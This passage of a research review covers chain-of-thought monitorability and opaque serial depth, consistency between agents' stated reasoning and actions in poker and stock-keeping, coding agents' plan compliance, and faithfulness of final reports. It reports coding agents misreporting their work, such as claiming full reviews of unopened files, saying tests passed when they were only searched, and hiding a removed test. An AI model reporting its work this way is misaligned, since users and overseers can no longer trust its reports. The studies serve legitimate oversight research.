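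### Why long computations need written steps

According to the theory of computation, one general reason written reasoning matters is that a single pass through a model's layers allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that T written steps allow on the order of T serial computations. The number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that written steps add little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but add real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length itself.

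In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express this as a number for individual models. They describe a model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A model's opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit for its computation, counting only stretches between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens.

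The shallowest circuit is hard to find, so the researchers calculated upper bounds on its depth. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning allows a much longer computation, but at least part of that computation has to pass through the text.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model can achieve without the content of its reasoning. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. A model whose reasoning is replaced with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or the question repeated, can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. One task is to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. As the series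 grows, the ceiling falls to chance, which is 1 in 60. Small transformers that had learned to write down each intermediate result solved this task at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those results.

The file locks are much easier. A file is in its initial lock state after an even number of toggles and in the opposite state after an odd number, as long as the agent itself doesn't change the lock. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is called the parity problem, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs only two layers to solve it. An eight-turn episode has just three toggles, so the theory doesn't explain why these models need to write out their reasoning about the locks. They could in principle track the toggles in a single pass, but apparently haven't learned to do so reliably.

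Qwen3.5-9B may show the same gap between what an architecture allows and what a model has learned. It is a hybrid model, which combines ordinary attention with a faster variant called linear attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that hybrid models can represent harder forms of state tracking than ordinary transformers can, but Qwen3.5-9B's answers about toggled files were barely better than guessing.

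Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing, but it doesn't show that what the model writes is readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as interpretable if the model learned to produce it from ordinary text and similar material, even if later training has garbled the reasoning. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their version of the measure.

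This could change quickly if developers adopt models that pass activations instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. A thousand such steps would make the opaque serial depth a thousand times that of a single pass. An experiment that swaps such a model's visible text, as the file-lock experiment did, could miss most of the computation behind the model's actions.

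## Whether stated conclusions follow from the reasoning and actions from the conclusions

The file-lock agents often had the right fact in their prompt and still broke the rule about locked files. Some failures therefore seem to happen between having the facts and drawing a conclusion. Wang's checks on agents that play Texas Hold'em poker can locate such failures because the checks test the step from reasoning to decision separately from the step from decision to action.

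### Equity, pot odds and one hand

Poker suits this test because two numbers are enough to suggest a reasonable action. Equity is a player's chance of winning the hand, which a program can estimate by dealing the unseen cards at random many times. Pot odds compare the cost of calling (matching the current bet) with the size of the pot:

pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call).

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player who calls with equity e gets back 60e chips on average if nobody bets again, so calling beats folding when e is above 0.167. With an equity of 0.42, the average gain is 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips.

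Wang's simulator used these numbers to choose a reference action for every decision: fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is up to 0.05 above them, and raise if it is higher. It estimated equity from 500 random deals. The rule for choosing actions is approximate, because nobody can calculate optimal play exactly for a game of this size with several players.

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that its equity was 0.42 and the pot odds were 0.167. On the next line it wrote the rule to raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds. The threshold was therefore 0.217, so the rule implied a raise. But the model decided to call. It explained that a call was profitable, but that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents didn't justify a raise.

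The decision didn't follow from the rule. The action did match the decision, so checking only whether those two matched would miss the error.

### Reading the decision from free text or from a label

Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Four copies of the same model played each other, each with a different prompt:

- The baseline prompt asked for an action without any reasoning.
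- The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason step by step and write its decision on a labelled line before the action.
- The persona prompt asked the model to play few hands but play them aggressively, without written reasoning.
- The rule prompt told the model to fold if equity was below the pot odds and otherwise to call or raise, also without written reasoning.

In separate runs, Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner used a fifth prompt, which asked for labelled lines with the equity, pot odds, rule and decision.

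The table shows how often the stated decision and the action disagreed, and in how many responses the program could find a decision.

| | Free text, disagreed | Free text, decision found | Labelled line, disagreed | Labelled line, decision found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

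The free-text parser searched for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and treated the last one it found as the agent's conclusion. If an agent wrote that it should raise, although with a weaker hand it would be best to call, the parser would record a call. When the agent then raised, the program would count a contradiction.

The parser probably doesn't explain the whole difference for Haiku. The confidence intervals imply that the 26.4% comes from about 200 decisions and the 0.7% from about 1,900, the size of the run with four labelled lines, so the two figures seem to come from different prompts. A labelled decision also makes agreement easier, because the model only has to copy a word it has just written. The low rates show that these agents reliably carry out a decision once they have stated it explicitly. Measuring how often they contradict themselves in free text would require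 reading a sample of the responses.

DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4% is based on only the 1,261 of 2,036 responses (62%) that had a readable label. The model writes its reasoning in a separate field, and it sometimes ended its turn before giving the labelled answer. If this happened more often on difficult hands, the 1.4% mostly describes easier ones.

### Where the wrong decisions came from

In the run with four labelled lines, Haiku's decisions matched the reference action 62.1% of the time. For both Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner, Wang sorted the mismatches in which all four lines were readable.

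| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input: stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule: decision doesn't follow from the stated numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline: equity close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

As a share of all readable decisions, misapplied rules made up 11.3% for Haiku and 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

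Wang describes this as a check of internal consistency that doesn't depend on the reference action, but it partly does, because the analysis only examines decisions that differ from the reference. Suppose an agent overestimates its equity, ignores the raise its rule implies, and calls. If the reference action is also a call, the analysis doesn't count the misapplied rule.

In 99.5% of its 218 misapplications, Haiku erred toward caution, calling, checking or folding when the rule implied a raise. Most of these decisions were not close, since the stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that if the model were simply bad at comparing numbers, it would err in both directions.

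That argument depends on how often the rule implied each action. When the rule implies a raise, any departure from it can only be more cautious. The rule implies a raise very often in some situations, such as when nobody has bet. A call then costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so any equity above 0.05 implies a raise. The 99.5% would be more informative next to the number of decisions in which the rule implied a fold or a call, where the model could have been too bold.

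DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely broke the rule, but about four-fifths of its large errors in estimating equity were underestimates. An agent that underestimates its equity can fold and still follow the rule. The model may just have been bad at estimating equity, or it may have settled on a cautious action in its long separate reasoning and then written an equity estimate to justify it. Checking the labelled lines against each other can't distinguish these explanations.

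### Whether the stated rule is the rule the model uses

The prompt dictated the line stating the rule word for word, although Wang calls the rule the agent's own. Writing that line shows that the model can copy an instruction, but not that it used the rule to decide. Haiku's remark about marginal strength may be closer to its real reason, but the remark comes after the decision in the log and could be a justification.

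The model may also use a different equity from the one it states. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the models' statements in games that included a simplified form of poker, where the hidden fact was an opponent's card.

It is also unclear whether a good player should follow this rule. Pot odds show whether a call is better than a fold, but not whether a raise is better than a call. Suppose the agent has an equity of 0.42 and raises by an extra 20 chips. If one opponent matches the raise, the agent's average result changes by 0.42 × 40 − 20 = −3.2 chips. If two opponents match it, the change is 0.42 × 60 − 20 = +5.2 chips. This calculation ignores the chance that everyone might fold and the fact that opponents who stay in tend to have better hands. Haiku's call contradicted the rule it had written, but it may have been a reasonable play.

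Wang also tried a prompt that told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and raise even with a weak-looking hand. Haiku then misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%, and its agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Wang concludes that the model's caution is partly a habit of hedging that a prompt can change. Another explanation is that the first prompt asked the model both to win chips as an expert and to write out a crude rule, and the new wording made clear which took priority. The rise in agreement doesn't show better play, because the reference action comes from almost the same rule. The remaining 6.8% is stronger evidence of a failure, because in those cases the model disobeyed an explicit instruction.

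The rule prompt from the main experiment did not reliably help. With it, Haiku agreed with the reference action in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 61.0% for the chain-of-thought prompt. For Flash-Lite, it gave the lowest agreement of the four prompts, at 49.3%. DeepSeek-Reasoner did best with it, at 59.9%, but the differences between its prompts weren't statistically significant. Wang suggests that Haiku knows the rule but has difficulty applying it. However, the prompt said only to "call or raise" when equity was above the pot odds, whereas the reference usually required a raise, so a model could follow the prompt exactly and still be counted as wrong.

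In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had the open-weight model Gemma 2 27B repeatedly choose between buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use the upper confidence bound method, which scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. In 87% of its rationales, the model correctly calculated which button scored highest. But it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. This is clearer evidence than Haiku's call because the method is a standard and very effective solution to this problem, which makes departures from it harder to defend. But Gemma 2 is much weaker than current models.

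### Letting another model judge the agreement

Most reasoning doesn't come with labelled lines, so researchers often use a language model to check whether the reasoning agrees with the action. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* with 20 traces per model from two-player games. GPT-4.1-mini scored a trace 0 if the reasoning clearly pointed to a different action, 1 if it was ambiguous or supported several actions, and 2 if it fully supported the action. The table shows the average scores.

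| | Leduc Hold'em (six cards) | Limit Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.85 | 1.88 |

Dai and colleagues take the scores below 2 as evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, like the one other researchers reported in tool use. But an average doesn't show how often the models contradicted themselves. For example, an average score of 1.85 over 20 traces could mean that three traces were ambiguous and none contradicted the action.

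The judge also had to assess both links at once, by deciding whether the reasoning implied the final action. A single score for agreement can't represent two of the paper's examples well. According to Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised. In the trace they print, however, the model calls the hand "decent" and concludes that a raise is optimal, so its action matches its conclusion and the mistake is in the reasoning. In the other example, GPT-4o argues that folding would save chips, concludes that the best decision is to call, and then folds. The fold contradicts the stated conclusion but fits the argument before it.

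The validation of the judge was thin. The researchers used GPT-5 to produce 20 professional-style traces, and the judge gave all of them full marks. A judge that never marked a trace down would also have passed this test. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions using a small set of good, medium and poor traces, but they don't report testing it on new traces with known contradictions.

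They also compared GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 as judges of one trained model, and the average scores were close (1.94 and 1.90). Judges with similar averages can still disagree on many individual traces. For one type of hint in Young's data, two classifiers gave faithfulness rates of 80.6% and 77.7% but disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces.

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a model to infer which action a phone agent's reasoning implied. They then compared both the inferred action and the agent's actual action with the correct one. On one benchmark, even the largest agents, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned to the correct action but took a different one in more than 10% of steps. This is far more than the 0.7% to 1.8% in poker.

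Part of the difference probably comes from the task. A poker agent has to repeat one word, whereas a phone agent that has decided to tap a button must also give the right position on the screen. The method may also exaggerate the gap. The model that inferred the action could see the screen and, for some agents, the earlier steps, so it could work out the correct action itself when the reasoning was vague. Running it with an unrelated trace would show how often this happens. Dong and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators, but they discarded traces on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide, so the reported accuracy applies only to clear cases.

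### Correct diagnoses and costly orders

Newer models also respond poorly to problems they have correctly named. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the agent saw signs of hidden problems, such as long waits at the port, then explained its thinking and placed an order. A grader model, GPT-5-mini, recorded which problems the agent named in its explanation.

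The researchers compared the agent's total cost C with two reference policies:

skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference).

The simple policy orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores all signs of trouble. The reference policy calculates the probability of each hidden problem from the same observations as the agent, simulates possible futures and picks the cheapest action. All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problem began. But their skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worse on average than the simple policy.

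The models underreacted to some disruptions and overreacted to others. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port but later ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck in the same congestion, and the run ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, although weekly demand was about 20. A test that measured only empty shelves would have missed this kind of overreaction.

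Deb and Krishnan's grader had a narrower task than judging whether an explanation supports an order, and they checked it more carefully than Dai and colleagues checked theirs. They read a sample of its labels by hand and compared the grader with a second model. The two graders gave exactly the same list of problems in only 43% of sampled weeks, but agreed 89% of the time on which real problems the agent had named.

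Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on problems rather than recognising them. But naming a problem is much easier than predicting how long it will last. The reference policy used the true probabilities that each problem would start, continue or end, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the bad orders may therefore have followed sensibly from bad forecasts.

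## Whether agents follow their plans and report what they did

In the poker and stock-keeping experiments, researchers compared each decision with the reasoning the agent wrote just before it. A coding agent may take dozens of actions between reading its instructions and sending the user a final message. A task that long has three more links: from the instructions to a plan, from the plan to the actions, and from the actions to the agent's report. Most of the evidence on these links comes from software work, where researchers can compare what the agent wrote with the scaffold's log of every tool call.

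### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model tries to fix a reported bug in a real code repository. Its standard prompt gives the model a plan with four phases:

- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduction (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the code to fix the bug.
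- Validation (V): run the reproduction test again and write new tests to check the patch.

Nothing in the scaffold enforces the plan. The researchers used fixed rules to assign each action to a phase, which turns a run into a string of letters. They then calculated three measures of how well the string fits the plan:

phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run ÷ planned phases

order compliance = largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order ÷ planned phases

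phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ phases that occur in the plan, the run or both.

The overall score, plan compliance, is the cube root of the product of phase compliance, order compliance and fidelity. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, runs the repository's existing tests (T), and then writes and runs a new test. The string is N P T V. Three of the four planned phases occur, so phase compliance is 0.75. Those three are in the right order, so order compliance is also 0.75. Running existing tests is not in the plan, so it adds a fifth phase to the four planned ones, and fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. Plan compliance is (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.77.

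Skipping a phase lowers two of the three measures. An agent that skips reproduction but otherwise follows the plan scores 0.83, while one that completes all four phases but starts with reproduction scores 0.91. The score does not measure quality, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

### Removing and changing the plan

The main experiment used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and four models well behind the current frontier. Each model worked with the standard plan, no plan, and six altered plans.

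| | Behaviour with the standard plan | Behaviour with no plan | Drop in bugs fixed without the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All four phases in order, plus existing tests | Mostly the same | Small |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips reproduction, especially on easy bugs | Similar | Small |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Few extra phases, but omits or reorders planned ones | Mostly navigates, then patches | Larger |
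| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest compliance | Mostly navigates, then patches | Largest |

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. This is good evidence that the plan influences what agents do, because the researchers changed the plan and kept the task the same. Oddly, performance fell most for the two models that followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't follow it properly.

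High compliance is much weaker evidence that the plan influenced the agent. Devstral-small followed the standard plan closely, but it did much the same when it had no plan. When the researchers changed the plan to put reproduction after patching, it still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the reordered plan required, but it had also done this with no plan. Telling whether an agent is following a plan or doing what it would have done anyway requires comparing how closely its actions match the plan when it has that plan and when it has a different one or none.

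The scores for the reordered plan may also be misleading. The study counts a new test as reproduction only if the agent writes it before editing the application's code. Unless the researchers changed this rule, an agent that followed the reordered plan exactly would appear to have skipped reproduction.

Agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini fixed considerably fewer bugs when the plan left out validation, a phase in which it usually caught and corrected bad patches. DeepSeek-R1 also did badly with incomplete plans, but much of this had little to do with planning. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs, and those runs ended early. Because these runs both failed and missed phases, they make compliance look more closely related to success than it is.

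With the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but there was no clear difference for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs had slightly higher compliance, though this could be chance. That model followed the plan more closely on harder bugs, so difficulty could have both raised its compliance and lowered its success.

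The researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose bugs are less likely to be in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent more of their runs navigating and patching without reaching validation. This comparison uses only the 31 of 266 bugs that at least one model could fix with the standard plan, so it describes the easier part of the benchmark.

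Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the plan, but left the other three models' compliance about the same. Liu and colleagues think reminders help because file contents and error messages fill the prompt during a long run and draw the model's attention away from the original plan.

### Good and bad reasons to leave a plan

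An agent that departs from its plan may have lost track of it or learned something new. For example, if a bug report already includes a failing test, an agent can reasonably skip writing another one. A plan can also go out of date, as the notes about file locks did.

Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 bugs per model that the model fixed without the plan but consistently failed to fix with it. With the plan, the models wrote incorrect reproduction tests and then repeatedly patched and tested, whereas without it they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers note that the models may have remembered these patches from training, in which case skipping the test was not necessarily good judgement. They conclude that strict compliance with the plan is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

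Agents also depart from plans they write themselves. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Departing further from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Developers edit code for many reasons, though, so this is a crude test of whether the departures were mistakes.

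Distinguishing a sound departure from a plan from a failure to follow it requires judging the plan as well as the actions. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this, named after goals, plans and actions. Plan quality is how well a plan suits the goal, and plan adherence is how closely the actions match the plan. If the agent changes its plan, one model judge assesses whether the new plan addresses the reason for the change, and another compares the later actions with the new plan. Other judges assess tool use, logical consistency, efficiency and whether the agent met the goal.

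The researchers tested the specialised judges on 59 runs of a research agent in which people had labelled 281 errors. Together, the judges found 95.0% of the errors and correctly located 85.8%. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 54.8%. These figures don't count false alarms, and a set of specialised judges has more chances to flag something than one general judge. On average, the specialised judges agreed with people 73.1% of the time.

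Agreement was 82.3% for a data agent made by Snowflake, where several of the researchers work. This figure comes from 17 runs and covers only logical consistency and efficiency, not judgements about plans. The logs of this agent and of a coding agent in a third dataset did not show their plans, so plan adherence could be measured in only one of the three datasets.

The judges can take into account why an agent left its plan, which the fixed rules in *From Plan to Action* can't. But the judges' scores vary across repeated runs, while fixed rules always give the same score. The plan-quality judge was the least consistent before the researchers refined the prompts.

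Even if an agent writes a good plan and follows it, the plan may not have caused the actions. The model might have taken the same steps anyway because of the task or its training. The written plan may also differ from any plan that a probe could decode from the activations. To test whether the written plan influences the actions, researchers would have to replace it with a different but equally reasonable one and check whether the actions change.

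### Two abilities in planning tests

An agent can also fail because it can't make a workable plan. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Some were about which actions are possible now and what they would change. Others were about what could ever become true, or what every successful plan must pass through.

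The researchers fitted statistical models that explain right and wrong answers by hidden abilities. The one they preferred has two abilities, with the probability of a correct answer given by

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how difficult the question is for each ability, and σ turns a number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, but the second, structural enumeration, stayed about the same.

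The two-ability model predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a one-ability model. This improvement supports treating the scores as two-dimensional, but it doesn't show that a language model has two planning mechanisms, because the abilities summarise how scores vary across the language models tested. Scores on two groups of questions could vary separately because training data covers one group better, or because one requires longer answers, even if each language model handles both groups in the same way.

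Huang and colleagues also varied what the model had to work out. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of reachable states, its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%. This is better evidence that listing the reachable states limits accuracy on these questions. But the supplied information did not help with another type of question in the same group, where accuracy was 52.3% with it and 53.8% without. Neither result shows which part of the network is responsible.

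### Standing instructions in project files

Developers often give agents standing instructions in a project file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether the code that agents later committed followed these instructions.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of such files. It classified 6,552 as clear, actionable and checkable from the resulting files. An instruction like "run the linter" isn't checkable this way because it may leave no trace. Another model wrote scripts to check the instructions, and 4,123 instructions had a script that passed automated tests. Of these, 2,053 applied to at least one commit.

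Mean compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the average. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Part of this split comes from small samples, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and about a quarter had only one. But agents still complied either always or never for 86.2% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits.

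Faulty scripts could also produce this pattern, because some give nearly the same result whatever the agent does. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly checked their instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instructions, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with this mistake would fail almost every commit. Many other faulty scripts passed any commit in which they found no violation, even if it contained nothing relevant to the instruction. The researchers filtered out commits with the wrong file types, but any irrelevant commits that remained would tend to pass.

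The 59.8% also doesn't measure how much the instructions changed the agents' behaviour. An agent may use a project's naming style because the existing code does, and the study has no comparison with agents working without the instruction. The scripts check whole files before and after a commit, so code that was already there can count for or against an agent. Mean compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex, but these agents worked on different projects with different instructions.

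### What final reports leave out

After a long task, many users read only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the logs and found that the messages mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

The counting method makes a low figure almost inevitable. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and each claim could match at most one action, so at most 6.8% of the actions could count as reported. Even an accurate summary such as "I updated all twelve configuration files" would appear to leave out most of the work. The researchers also treated only the last message of a session as the report, so if a developer made several requests, anything the agent had reported earlier counted as missing.

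In another test, a language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. These lists had an average F1 score of 0.202 against the logs, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Short reports score low on this test too, even when they are accurate. For example, a list of six correct actions from a log of 59 has perfect precision but a recall of 6/59, which gives an F1 of 0.18. These results show that the reports are short, but not that they are wrong or leave out what the user needs.

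*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a reader needs. At successive points in the work, it tests how well one can answer questions about the task's state from the agent's reports, compared with its execution record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the original plan more than the actual work. They turned the plan, log and report into sequences of action types and calculated

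divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report.

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. The agent then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so drift is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

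Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, and drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log slightly better than the plan when agents kept to their plans, but resembled the plan more when agents departed furthest from them.

Some of this correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated, because both depend on the log. If a log contains no edits, any edits in the plan add to divergence and any edits in the report can add to drift. The researchers accounted for the lengths of the three sequences, but not for the mix of actions in them. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the correlation arises this way.

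Their measure of false claims failed validation. A language model judged whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match. It agreed with a human coder on 56% of a set of 99 such claims, with a Cohen's κ of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human accepted 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support.

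In one hand-checked case, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, although its log contained only commands that inspected an existing test run and read files.

### Claims to have reviewed unopened files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench around whether agents opened files, which is easier to check than whether their work supports a general claim. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

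In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A language model then judged whether the agent's final message and saved report disclosed this. The table shows six of the agent models.

| | Runs with unopened files | Of these: claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
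| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if the agent falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the gaps in it. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The prompt asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so an agent that had read selectively had a natural place to mention it.

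The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, so the false claim itself doesn't make an agent miss defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. A false claim is dangerous because it leaves the user with no reason to check the files the agent skipped.

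In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to delegate work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes by the main agent. The researchers define overclaiming by evidence in the agent's context, but when a subagent skips a file, the main agent may have only the subagent's summary.

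These rates probably don't apply to ordinary coding tasks. The researchers designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. That figure counts only severe cases, as a share of all sessions, so it doesn't contradict the 80.4%.

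In one of those sessions, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. The reasoning trace was more accurate than the report, so a user who could read the trace would have learned about the missing test.

Many misleading reports describe a real action but overstate what it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, to test whether a plugin would start. After the test, the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. The paper recommends that agents report only what their actions establish. In this case, the agent had established only that the plugin started in isolation with a mock client.
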